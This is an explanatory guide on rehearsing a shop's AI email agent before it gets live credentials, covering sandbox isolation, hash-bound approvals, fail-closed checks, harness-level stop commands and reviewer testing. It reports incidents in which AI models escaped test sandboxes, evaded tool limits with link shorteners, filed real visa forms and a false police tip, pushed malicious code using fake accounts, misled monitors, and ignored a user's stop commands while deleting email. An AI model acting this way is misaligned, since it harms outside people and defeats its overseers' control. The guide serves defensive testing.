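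Limits inside a tool are also easier to get around than limits on the connection. Several Claude models used link-shortening services to avoid a length limit that Anthropic had put on some of its fetch tools. A network rule that blocks every unlisted destination would have stopped the requests to the shortening services.

### Trying to get out

The owner should also make a deliberate attempt to reach the real service from the test machine. The attempt must fail, but how it fails matters. Suppose the owner runs a script on the test machine that sends Gmail a request to save a draft addressed to the shop itself:

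| Result | Network route to Gmail | Credential on the test machine |
|---|---|---|
| The connection never opens | Closed | Unknown |
| Gmail rejects the request for lack of a valid credential | Open | None that works |
| Gmail rejects the request for lack of permission | Open | A working token that cannot create drafts |
| The draft appears | Open | A working token that can change the mailbox |

A request that Gmail rejects for a missing credential has still left the simulation, because the rejection comes from Gmail's servers. It is easy to count this as a pass because no draft appears. A connection that never opens is a better result, but it doesn't show whether the machine also holds a live token that would work as soon as someone changed the network rule.

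For this reason, the shop should test the network and the credentials separately. For the network test, the owner temporarily gives the machine a valid token for a spare mailbox. If the rule fails, the draft appears in that mailbox, where no customer is involved. For the credential test, the owner removes the token, opens the route to Gmail for a minute while no agent is running, and sends the request with whatever credentials the machine supplies. Gmail should reject the request because it has no valid credential. The owner then closes the route and repeats the network test. The harness should be able to reach the model throughout, because a machine with no connection at all would pass the network test even if the rule didn't work.

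A script only tries the routes that its author thought of. Anthropic asks testers to have the model itself look for weaknesses, first by analysing the configuration and then by trying to escape. The model must stop and report if it succeeds, and people supervise it closely. The attempt runs without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. This test is worthwhile for an agent that can run code, especially since OpenAI's models escaped a test that had no open path out. For the shop's agent, with its two substitute tools, the script is probably enough.

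Anthropic wants testers to verify the configuration before every evaluation. Its experience suggests that one check at the start would not be enough. When Anthropic reviewed recent internal tests, it found misconfigurations that models had used, although none led to a compromise of outside systems.

### When a substitute breaks

In the practice-form case, the model submitted the real form once the practice copy was gone. Opus 4.7 and the research model also turned to the internet after they failed to reach their fictional targets. Anthropic now asks testers to confirm that each task is solvable, because agents often look for another way when a target is offline or a task can't be completed.

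The harness therefore has to distinguish an ordinary error from a failure of the simulation itself. If the agent requests an order for which the shop has no stored copy, the substitute is still working, so the agent can get an error and continue. If the whole file of stored orders is missing, or the substitute crashes, the harness should end the run before the model gets another turn and mark the run invalid. The harness must never fall back on the real tool. To test this, the owner can rename the file of stored orders and start a run. The record should end at the failed lookup, with no later output from the model.

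Anthropic has a broader safeguard of this kind, an automatic classifier that looks for attempts to probe or escape from a test environment, blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. But monitors that read the model's reasoning can be misled by it. Anthropic found that some of its after-the-fact monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. The shop can use a simpler rule and end the run whenever the network blocks a connection.

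### The service's own log

After a rehearsal, the owner should also check records that the test machine cannot alter. These are the drafts and sent messages in the real mailbox, and the access logs of the mail service and the order system. None of them should contain anything from the rehearsal. In shadow mode the staff are working in the same mailbox, so the owner has to look for entries from the test machine's network address or from the agent's registered application. An empty log is evidence of no contact only if the log would have recorded the action. The owner can test this by making one harmless request from another machine and checking whether it appears in the log and how long it takes to appear.

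The owner can't rely on other people to report a leak. The Philadelphia police website received the invented tip on July 18 and marked it as spam. Anthropic discovered it on September 28 and told the police on October 7. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) reports that a State Department official confirmed that an Anthropic model had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's live website. The department had not processed any of them. PJ Media dates 19 of them to August 2025, which would mean more than a year passed before Anthropic informed the department, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) dates them to August 2026. Anthropic has not named the agency in the practice-form case, so it is unclear whether that form was one of the 20.

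A service's log is only useful if the owner thinks to check it, and a leak may go somewhere unexpected, as when the Mythos 5 package reached 15 systems unrelated to the test. The shop should therefore also keep a log of every connection the test machine attempts. During a log-only run, the only destination in that log should be the model provider.

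## What should be verified before the agent receives a real credential?

Once the owner has isolated the rehearsal machine, the shop can use it to test the rest of the authority loop. In the earlier log-only runs, the harness answered every draft request immediately. In these tests, as in live use, it holds each request, waits for approval, rechecks the facts and passes the request to a connector. The test connector is a substitute that has no credential and only counts and stores what it receives.

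Most of the tests don't need the model. A well-behaved model might complete a thousand runs without producing a forbidden tool call, so the log would contain no evidence of how the harness handles one. Whoever built the harness should write the bad tool calls by hand and submit them as if they came from the model. If the harness blocks them correctly, the connector's call count stays at zero. The tests should also include one good request with a valid approval, which should bring the count to exactly one, because a harness that blocked everything would pass all the other tests.

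### Four reasons to refuse

UT Austin's slides separate four reasons to reject a request: its form, its targets, the policy and the lack of an approval.

A malformed request is one the harness cannot interpret. The test call might leave out the body, or include a customer's name before the address where Google accepts only the address. The harness should reject the call before looking anything up.

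A well-formed request can also refer to something that doesn't exist. Here the test call replies to message "msg-9999", which isn't in the mailbox. This is a realistic mistake, since *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists calls to real tools with incorrect parameters among the known failures of agents. A harness that checks only the format of the ID would pass the call on.

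To test the forbidden action, the tester submits a call that replies to a real message but adds a blind copy. The policy check should reject this call even if the tester attaches a valid approval. In UT Austin's sample code, the policy check runs before the approval check, so a hasty approval cannot override a rule.

The last call is an ordinary draft that the policy allows, submitted without an approval. It should stay pending. If it reaches the connector, the harness is treating "allowed" as "approved". Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop knowledge base updates* has a working example in which the software checks the model's arguments, records the write as pending and stops before running it. A person can then approve or reject the write, and can roll it back after approving it. The sample code sets no time limit on an approval, so a team that copied it would have to add one.

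Each test call should contain only one fault. If a call has both a bad address and a blind copy, validation rejects it before the policy check runs. The tester should also compare the recorded reason with the expected one, because a refusal for the wrong reason can hide a broken check.

The agent may try something else after a refusal. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, describes an interviewee who refused several permission requests and found that the agent carried on with another approach. One test should therefore check how the real model responds to a refusal. After the harness refuses the blind copy, the agent might put the same address in the ordinary copy field, so the policy rule has to cover every field that can hold an address.

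### Binding an approval to one draft

Suppose the model asks to save a reply to message "msg-1042", the question about a late parcel. The harness turns the request into an intent:

```
{
  "operation": "create_draft",
  "account": "support@shop.example",
  "arguments": {
    "to": ["customer@example.com"],
    "cc": [],
    "bcc": [],
    "subject": "Re: Where is my parcel?",
    "body": "Hello, your parcel left our warehouse on Monday
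             and should reach you on Thursday.",
    "replyToMessageId": "msg-1042"
  },
  "preconditions": {
    "latest_message_in_thread": "msg-1042",
    "drafts_in_thread": 0,
    "delivery_date": "2026-12-03"
  }
}
```

The model supplied the reply. The harness added the account and the preconditions, which are the facts that must stay true for the approval to make sense. In UT Austin's example of a make-up quiz, the intent specifies the course, the students and the opening times, and the preconditions are that nobody has attempted the quiz and that it is still unpublished.

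The harness then uses a function such as SHA-256 to compute a hash of the intent, which is a short fingerprint of its text. The same text always has the same hash, and changing even one letter changes the hash. Two programs can write the same fields in a different order, which would also change the hash, so the harness has to put the intent into a standard form before hashing it. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) uses the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, a published standard, for this.

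When the owner approves the draft, the harness stores an approval with the fields from UT Austin's design. The hash and the nonce, a random number for one use only, are invented and shortened here:

```
{
  "intent_sha256": "7c1e...",
  "approver": "owner",
  "issued_at":  "2026-12-01T09:20:00Z",
  "expires_at": "2026-12-01T09:35:00Z",
  "nonce": "e81f..."
}
```

Before execution, the harness makes three checks:

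```
require(now < approval.expires_at)
require(hash(current_intent) == approval.intent_sha256)
require(mark_used_once(approval.nonce))
```

European payment rules use the same principle. Kodathala and colleagues explain that the code authorising a remote payment must be linked to the amount and the payee, and that changing either invalidates the code.

**The recipient changes after approval.** At 09:22 the tester replaces the recipient and submits the draft with the owner's approval. The new address should be another one the shop has on file for the same customer, because the policy should block a stranger's address before the approval check runs. Validation passes, the policy allows the draft and the approval hasn't expired. But the hash of the current intent is now "d05a...", which doesn't match "7c1e...", so the second check rejects the request. The third check never runs, so the nonce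 stays unused and the owner's approval still works for the original draft until 09:35.

**The approval has expired.** The tester restores the original recipient and sets the harness's clock to 09:36. The hash matches and nobody has used the nonce, but the first check rejects the request. The owner would have to approve the draft again.

**The approval has been used.** The owner approves the original draft again at 09:40, with a new nonce. At 09:41 the tester submits the draft, and the connector's count goes from zero to one. At 09:42 the tester submits the same request again. The hash matches and the approval is valid until 09:55, so only the nonce check can stop a second draft. The count should stay at one.

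The tester should also submit two copies of the approval at the same moment. If the harness looks up the nonce in one step and marks it as used in another, both copies may get through. The tester can also restore a copy of the run saved before the first submission and resubmit the approval. If the list of used nonces is part of that saved copy, the old approval will work a second time.

These faults are common in existing toolkits. Kodathala and colleagues audited the approval features of ten agent runtimes, which a shop might use as its harness. In four of the eight approval mechanisms where they could measure binding, the action could change between approval and execution. In five mechanisms, an approval worked only once in normal use but could be reused after a run was restored, because it had no nonce or expiry of its own. The audit covers the features as documented, and a careful developer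 can close several of the gaps.

The shop can avoid the changed-recipient problem by storing the approved request and executing only that copy, so the agent cannot submit a different one. Silverlock also recommends that the software freeze the complete request, authorise it and then execute that same request. *Agenra* (2026) formally proves that, in its own design, each approval matches one exact call and releases at most one, even if the tool then fails. The proof assumes that every protected call passes through the checker, which the shop has to confirm by testing. Because a failed call still uses up its approval, the owner must approve again after an error, a reasonable precaution when Gmail might have saved the draft before the error occurred.

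A matching hash doesn't show who gave the approval. If the agent can write to where the harness stores approvals, it can approve its own drafts. The owner's "yes" must therefore arrive through a page or app that the agent cannot use, and the harness should ignore a "yes" in the agent's chat. A tester can check this by submitting an approval with only the agent's access, which the harness should refuse.

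### Rechecking the facts

Suppose the owner approves the draft at 09:20 and an employee answers the customer at 09:25. The hash still matches because it covers the preconditions as the owner saw them, so the harness has to look up the current facts and compare them with those preconditions.

The tester can simulate this by adding the employee's answer to the stored copy of the conversation. The latest message is then no longer "msg-1042", and the harness should reject the draft. Two more tests cover the other preconditions. One changes the delivery date in the stored order, and the other adds an existing draft to the conversation. In all three cases, the connector's count should stay at zero.

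According to UT Austin's slides, a blocked action should return a reason, the current state and a new proposed intent. For the changed delivery date, the owner would see a corrected draft and the carrier's new estimate of Friday. The corrected draft needs its own approval, however small the change.

The owner has to choose which facts to list. If the list leaves out the delivery date and that date changes, the harness will save a reply that promises the old one. If the list includes trivial details, such as whether a message is marked as read, approvals will keep failing needlessly. A sensible test is whether the owner would want to see the draft again if the fact changed. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, similarly refuses to run an approved script if its file changes before execution, although its documentation describes this check as best-effort.

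### When nobody answers

If the policy service crashes or the owner is asleep, a system that blocks the action fails closed, and one that allows it fails open. Some widely used software fails open by default.

Open Policy Agent's *Failing Closed* describes the default in Gatekeeper, which enforces rules on Kubernetes systems. If Kubernetes can't reach Gatekeeper, it accepts requests without checking them against the rules, and a later audit is supposed to find any violations. That may be tolerable for a server setting that someone can change back, but the audit would come too late for an email the agent had already sent.

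Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can run a developer's script, called a hook, to check tool calls. According to Anthropic's 2025 documentation, a hook blocks a call by ending with exit code 2, while any other error code lets the call continue. A Python script that crashes normally ends with code 1, so a bug in the safety check could disable it without anyone noticing. According to the third-party guide claude.nagdy.me, a failed hook still doesn't stop most actions by default, but newer versions have a setting that makes it block them. By contrast, in unattended runs with no permission mode set, Claude Code denies calls that need approval unless a rule or hook allows them.

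The log can fail as well. TYPO3's *ADR-132* (2026), a design record from a content management system, describes a defect in the code that recorded approvals. The code caught every error, wrote a warning and continued, so an agent could carry out an approved destructive action with no record of who had approved it.

To test the shop's harness, someone should turn the policy service off, then make it too slow to answer, then have it return a misspelled verdict such as "alow". They should also leave one approval request unanswered and make the log read-only. No request should reach the connector in any of these tests. Failing closed disrupts the shop very little, because the staff can answer customers themselves, as they did before, if the owner is away for a weekend.

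### A stop command outside the chat

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent started deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. A model might not read a message telling it to stop until it finishes its current step.

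The stop command should therefore go to the harness. When the owner presses the button, the harness sets a flag, refuses all new tool calls and cancels every unused approval. It checks the flag when a call arrives and again just before the connector sends anything, because the owner may press the button while a draft is waiting for approval.

The test should assume that the agent ignores the stop command. The owner presses stop while an approved draft is waiting for execution, and a script keeps submitting tool calls. The harness should refuse all of them, including the approved draft. The tester then restarts the harness and submits the same draft again. The harness should require a new approval before executing it.

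A stop command can't take back a request that has already been sent. Mistral's *Safety and approvals* guide for Work, an agent product, warns that the stop button comes with no guarantee and that users should consider an action done once it has reached the outside system. When the owner presses stop, the harness should list any requests it has already sent so that someone can check them.

### A log that works without the model

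The harness should write a receipt for every draft. The one for the successful test at 09:41 might look like this:

```
{
  "intent_sha256": "7c1e...",
  "policy": { "verdict": "needs approval", "rule": "support-drafts" },
  "approval": { "approver": "owner", "nonce": "b47a..." },
  "rechecked": {
    "latest_message_in_thread": "msg-1042",
    "drafts_in_thread": 0,
    "delivery_date": "2026-12-03"
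  },
  "connector": "substitute",
  "executed": false,
  "draft_id": null,
  "observed_draft": null
}
```

In live use, the harness will fill in the last two fields with Gmail's ID and what it found when it read the draft back. The harness must also store the full intent, because nobody can recover the text of a reply from its hash. UT Austin's design adds the predicted effect, the credential's scope and a plan for undoing the action.

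To test the log, the shop removes everything the model wrote about its own actions and gives the rest to an employee who wasn't there. The employee picks a few drafts, including a refused one, and explains what the agent requested, which rule applied, who approved it and what reached the connector. If the employee has to guess, the log is missing a field. The number of requests in the log should also match the connector's count. Silverlock notes that a useful log doesn't have to capture all prompts and reasoning, which helps a shop that wants to store less customer data.

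The agent might also claim to have saved a draft when it never made the call. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) proposes that the software running the tools (the harness) sign each receipt with a key that the model doesn't have. The receipt contains hashes of the tool's input and output, and a claim without a matching receipt is immediately suspect. A signature doesn't make the contents true, though, since a faulty harness would sign incorrect results too. The verification step therefore needs its own test, in which the substitute returns a saved draft with the wrong recipient. The harness should raise an alarm instead of reporting success.

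A small shop can probably do without signed receipts for drafts in its own mailbox. They would matter more if the shop had to prove to someone else who approved a reply. IETF's *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), an early draft of an internet standard, describes receipts for a named person's approval of one exact action. Kodathala and colleagues looked at ten runtimes and, by their own reading, found none that produces an approval record an outsider could verify.

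### Does the reviewer catch mistakes?

All of these checks can work perfectly and still release a wrong draft because the owner approved it without reading it.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Most of the permission requests are probably safe, so the high approval rate alone isn't evidence of carelessness.

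Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During a coding session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic used these results to promote an automated reviewer, and the testers had little to lose in a test environment. Still, the drop within sessions is hard to explain without fatigue or habit.

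Yan found better results among people who don't work in software. Participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of those seven. They did much worse when the extra action looked helpful. Of the 34, 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, while 21% approved a public post about the user's travels. The descriptions were in plain language and the session was short, so an owner who reads replies to customers may be closer to this group than to Anthropic's testers. The helpful-looking errors are a concern for the shop because an unauthorised refund promise could look like good service.

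What the reviewer sees also matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had set the agent to run without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files.

Kodathala and colleagues tested a similar problem with 15 language models as approvers. All 15 approved an email when they saw the agent's own description of it, which left out a blind copy, but refused it when they saw a summary that separate software had built from the actual call. In *Shall We Approve?* (2026), an automated approver that received a report of each command's observed effects blocked 84.3% of dangerous commands and 1.0% of similar safe ones. Without the report, it blocked 61.8% of the safe ones. Both studies tested automated approvers rather than people, but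 the shop can apply the lesson with little work. The harness should build the approval screen from the intent, and show the reply next to the customer's message and the delivery date from the order system.

The shop can then run its own version of Anthropic's experiment. An employee plants wrong drafts among the genuine ones, with errors such as a wrong delivery date, another customer's address, a promise of a refund, or an answer to a question the customer didn't ask. The owner knows the test is happening but not which drafts are wrong. Some of the planted drafts should come late in a long session, and the harness must never execute one, even if the owner approves it. The employee counts both the planted drafts the owner catches and the good drafts the owner refuses, because an owner who refused everything would catch every error.

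If the owner misses too many, the shop can improve the screen, limit how many drafts the owner reviews in one sitting, or share the work. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers to protect their attention. They also warn that people lose the skills they need for oversight as they rely on automation, so a good score before launch may not last.

### Approve everything, or only what matters?

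According to Mistral's guide for Work, the product asks for approval before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an outside system. This rule is simple and doesn't require anyone to judge in advance which actions are risky, which reviewers may disagree about. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. Out of 125 actions, the pragmatic reviewer labelled 87 as safe and the cautious one 45. However, Mistral also offers an "Always allow" button for each function, which a user who tires of the prompts can press.

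The argument for requiring fewer approvals is that reviewers' attention runs out. Turan simulated a reviewer who is reliable for the first 25 requests and then gets worse. When the system sent every action to this reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent only the riskiest 64% of actions, 42% did. The simulation assumes that the reviewer tires, so it isn't evidence that people do, but Anthropic's drop from 17% to 5% makes the assumption plausible.

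Yan's study complicates this argument because, over its short session, asking people less often didn't make them more careful. In a second group, a model approved the routine actions and sent the other ten of 18 to participants, including all seven that went too far. Participants blocked 54% of those seven, no better than people who reviewed every action. A third group could set standing rules in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and later approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about.

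Automated review can also reduce the number of prompts. In Anthropic's experiment, its classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. *Shall We Approve?*, which promotes a rival method, tested Claude Code with the same feature on a different set of tasks and found that it still caused harm in 62.7% of the dangerous ones. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems.

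UT Austin's slides include other levels besides automatic reading and exact approval for email. A draft that others can see but anyone can undo needs only a notification, while deleting data needs two people or an emergency procedure. Under this scheme, the shop could let its agent save drafts without asking, since an employee reads each one before sending it.

For the first live connection, the owner should still approve every draft, but order lookups should run automatically. With perhaps twenty questions a day, the owner is unlikely to tire of this, and the approvals will test controls the shop will need if the agent ever sends email. The owner can stop approving drafts later if the receipts and the reviewer's scores support it, but sending email should still require approval.

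Whichever rule the shop chooses, the harness should limit how many requests can wait at once. Kodathala and colleagues could measure this in seven runtimes, and none had a limit within a run. Without one, a faulty agent could fill the owner's screen with requests until the owner absent-mindedly approves one.

### Before the credential

The owner should withhold the credential until every check below passes, and repeat the checks after any change to the harness, the policy or the approval screen. The owner needs to set the reviewer's required score before seeing the results.

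| Check | Input | Required result | Failure it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal request | An allowed draft with a valid approval | One request reaches the substitute connector | The harness blocks good requests or repeats them |
| Malformed request | A name in front of the address | Refusal for bad form | Validation is too loose |
| Nonexistent target | A reply to "msg-9999" | Refusal for an unknown message | Made-up IDs reach the service |
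| Forbidden action | A blind copy, with an approval attached | Refusal by policy | An approval can override a rule |
| Missing approval | An allowed draft with no approval | The draft stays pending | "Allowed" counts as "approved" |
| False approver | An approval made with the agent's access | Refusal | The agent can approve itself |
| Changed intent | A new recipient after approval | Refusal for a different hash | The approval covers more than one action |
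| Expired approval | The same draft after the deadline | Refusal for expiry | Old approvals stay usable |
| Reused approval | The same draft twice, two at once, and after a restored run | One request in total | One approval releases several actions |
| Changed facts | An employee answers first | Refusal, with a new proposal | The harness acts on outdated facts |
| Outage | No policy verdict, a garbled one, or no answer from the owner | No request goes out | Silence counts as permission |
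| Broken log | Read-only storage | No request goes out | Actions can happen without a record |
| Stop | Tool calls that continue after the command | Refusal of every call | Stopping depends on the model |
| Too many requests | Fifty drafts in one run | Refusal above the limit | The agent can wear the owner down |
| Verification | A saved draft with the wrong recipient | An alarm | An ID counts as proof of success |
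| Reconstruction | The log without the model's account | An employee can explain each decision | The record depends on the agent's story |
| Reviewer | Planted wrong drafts among good ones | The owner reaches the score set in advance | Approval has become a habit |

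## What can a clean log-only run not show?

By this point the shop may have a log of several hundred sensible drafts and a harness that refuses every bad request its builder could think of. The log shows what the agent does when its tools respond promptly, in the expected format, with a small amount of tidy data. Gmail and the order system won't always respond that way, and the model may behave differently in live work than in a simulation.

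### The agent never meets its own changes

A log-only run does not show the owner how the agent handles its own unfinished work. For example, a customer asks where her parcel is, and the agent requests a draft reply. An hour later, she writes again to say she needs the parcel by Wednesday. In live use, the first draft might still be waiting in the conversation, and the agent could leave it there or save a second one that contradicts it. In a log-only run, the first draft never existed, so the log contains two clean replies.

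The same gap affects any task in which one step depends on an earlier change. If the agent labels a message "answered" and later searches for unanswered ones, the same message will come up again, because the placeholder reported success without applying the label.

A harness could have a second language model keep track of such changes, a technique that goes back at least to ToolEmu, a research system from 2023. In *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) measured how well current models do this. They ran 400 tool calls in 167 small software environments and recorded each reply and the resulting data. Seven models then had to predict both, given the tool's code and the data from before the call. The models predicted the resulting data correctly at least 99% of the time when a call changed nothing, but only 10% to 23% of the time when it changed something.

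The error often didn't show in the reply. When four of the models failed on calls that made three or more changes, their replies were still exactly right 50% to 64% of the time. An agent would read "label applied" and continue, even though the simulated mailbox was already wrong.

The scoring was strict. A single wrong timestamp counted as a failure, and no model can know a timestamp without running the code. The researchers also switched off the models' extended reasoning. But saving a draft is a small change, and even on calls that made only one or two changes, the models scored between 22% and 50%. The shop could track saved drafts more reliably with a few lines of ordinary code that keep a list of them than with a model.

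### Errors, delays and conflicts

A placeholder immediately reports success every time. With a live connection, Gmail might save a draft but lose the connection before the agent receives the draft's ID, so a retry creates a second draft. The order system might take a minute to respond, or reject lookups because the agent has made too many. An employee might also be editing a draft while the agent works on the same conversation.

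The wording of an error can affect what the agent does next. "Too many requests, try again in 30 seconds" gives it a reason to wait. After a bare "error", it might retry immediately or guess the delivery date.

Simulated tools can easily lose the detail in a real server's error messages. *MCP-Persona* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use personal apps, checked its simulated tools against 50 real exchanges with 14 tools from Lark, a workplace app. Half of the exchanges had failed. The researchers recreated the situation before each exchange so that only the tools' logic could differ. A baseline simulator returned generic error messages instead of the server's specific codes. The benchmark's own simulated tools, which run as code, scored roughly three times as high as the baseline on two measures of similarity to the real responses. But similar text is only indirect evidence that an agent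 would act the same way.

The harness can also distort a rehearsal. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) measured how often models made up a tool's result in runs that ended in a wrong answer. The rate ranged from 0% to 42.5% across 13 models, and much of this came from how the harness read their output. In 462 of the 469 wrong runs in which commercial models made no tool call, the model had written a tool request and a final answer together. The harness accepted the answer and ended the run without carrying out the request. One open model made tool calls in 61% of runs with this harness and in 93.5% with its native tool-call format. If the shop rehearses with one harness and goes live with another, the rehearsal may be a poor guide to how the live agent will behave.

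### A toy inbox and a real one

The best-known failure of this kind happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. She is the researcher in Yan's example of an agent that ignored its user. OpenClaw had worked well for Yue on what she called a toy inbox. She then asked it to check her real inbox too and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to".

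In Yue's account, which Willison (2026) quotes, the real inbox was "too huge and triggered compaction". A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and this includes the chat and everything the agent has read, including emails. When the window fills up, the agent's software performs compaction, replacing the earlier text with a shorter summary. Yue says the agent lost her instruction during this step. It still had its main task, clearing out old email, and began to do it without asking.

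Yue's screenshot of the chat shows her asking the agent at 6:00 pm what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept running commands, including one labelled "Nuclear option" to trash everything older than February 15 that wasn't on its list of messages to keep. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it. She killed the processes there, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*.

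The screenshot supports the claims about the commands and the ignored messages, but the success on the toy inbox and the role of compaction rest on Yue's account. The agent apologised afterwards and promised to save her request as a permanent rule, but a model's explanation of its own behavior is not independent evidence. It is unclear how much she lost. According to the headline in Tom's Hardware, the agent wiped the inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes an attempt to delete emails and attributes the story to Yue.

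If her explanation is right, a log-only run could have exposed the problem, but only with an inbox large enough to trigger compaction. The toy inbox was presumably too small.

Yue could have found the other two weaknesses with the toy inbox. Her requirement for approval existed only as a sentence in the chat, and a test without approval would have revealed that. The stop command needed a test in the middle of a run, from the phone she would be using. Tom's Hardware reports that commenters told Yue that OpenClaw's code recognises a plain "stop". If so, her messages may have failed because they contained other words, which she could have discovered in a rehearsal. The harness-level stop described in the previous section doesn't depend on wording.

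The shop can largely avoid compaction by starting a new run for each customer's message, because an agent that works through the whole mailbox in one run is more likely to fill its context window. To test for the problem without thousands of emails, the owner can set a low context limit in the harness, so that compaction happens after a few messages, and then check whether the agent still follows its instructions.

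### Does the agent behave differently in a rehearsal?

An agent that suspects it is in a simulation might behave worse than it would in live use because nothing seems to be at stake, or better if it thinks someone is grading it. A few clues may be enough to make it suspicious. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran OpenClaw in a sandbox in 2026, the agent worked out the organisation's name and inferred the identity of one of its staff, despite countermeasures.

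Anthropic looked at the first possibility in September 2026, after its models had attacked real systems during tests. Researchers went back to points in the original transcripts, changed what the model had seen and let it continue. In the longer replays, another Claude model made up the tool results. The table below covers Claude Mythos 5 just before it committed to publishing a malicious package, and Claude Opus 4.7 during its attack on a real company.

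| Model | What the researchers added | Replays in which the model acted against the target |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the systems were real | About 45%, the same as without them |
| Mythos 5 | A line stating that the machine was on the public internet | 0% by the original route |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was years old | 67%, against 69% without it |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
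| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

With the signs of reality, the share of replays in which Mythos 5 noted that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but its actions stayed the same. After the unambiguous line, it abandoned the original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish the package. Opus 4.7 had already identified the company as real, and information about permission stopped it.

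AISI studied a separate incident from its own testing in July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and that Mythos 5 took actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

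Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed that case with simulated tools. They edited the compaction summary and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every replay, even after 16 edits indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. In separate trials, they asked the model about the attack, and after about four edits it usually answered that going ahead would harm a real person and was out of scope. When the summary also included a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays. Five other models also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would cause harm. Only Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked.

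The two investigations seem to disagree about whether clear information stops Mythos 5, but the position of the information may explain part of the difference. Anthropic put its line in the latest tool result, while AISI's edits were in a summary of earlier work. In Anthropic's replays, the scope reminder stopped the model 90% of the time when it was the last thing the model read, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. An agent like Yue's could therefore fail to follow an instruction even if the instruction survives compaction.

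The second possibility, that models behave better when they suspect a test, makes good results harder to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated security exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32% and Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%. The newer Claude models did so in 1% or fewer, but they were also much more likely to suspect that the exercise was an alignment test, so the researchers could not tell how much of the improvement was real. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its rate might differ on the real internet.

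In Anthropic's simulation of the incidents, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. In every harmful run, the model believed that something about the situation was fake. Anthropic warns against reading much into the absolute rates, because the software that ran the scenarios tried to provoke bad behavior and nobody knows how often similar conditions occur in live use. The models were also right that they were in a simulation. In the replays, a model may have continued harmful behavior simply because the transcript already contained some.

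None of these experiments involved customer email, and the evidence from Järviniemi and colleagues covers only security exercises. Anthropic did see boundary-crossing in simulated software and data tasks that couldn't be finished inside the sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of those runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. The shop's agent has a much easier job, and the worst rates come from a model that has newer replacements. But an impossible task can still lead an agent to overstep its limits, so the shop should let its agent hand staff any question it can't answer.

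The owner also has to decide how to count runs where the model's reasoning mentions a test. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behavior as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. If the agent promises a refund while reasoning that "this is only a test", the owner should count that as a failure. A good reply with the same remark is weaker evidence than one without it. A model that never mentions a test may still suspect one, since models don't always write down everything that influences them.

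### Closing the gaps

Each gap calls for a different addition to the log-only run, and none of these additions covers everything.

| Gap | Remedy | What it still leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never meets its own changes | A sandbox account that keeps drafts and labels between runs | The real account's history and settings |
| The real mailbox is much larger | Invented test data of the same size | Oddities that nobody thought to invent |
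| Real messages and orders are messier | Read-only access to real data | Whether writes work |
| Services fail or respond slowly | Injected errors | Failures that nobody listed |
| Two runs change the same conversation | A disposable write target, with several runs at once | How often this happens in live use |
| The agent may suspect a test | Real messages, with the live prompt and harness | Whether it still suspects one |

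To create test data, the owner can count the messages in the real mailbox, note the length of the longest conversations and generate a similar collection. It should include customers with two open orders, forwarded messages and order numbers with typos. Copying the real mailbox would be quicker, but it would put private messages in the sandbox account, which would then no longer be a harmless target.

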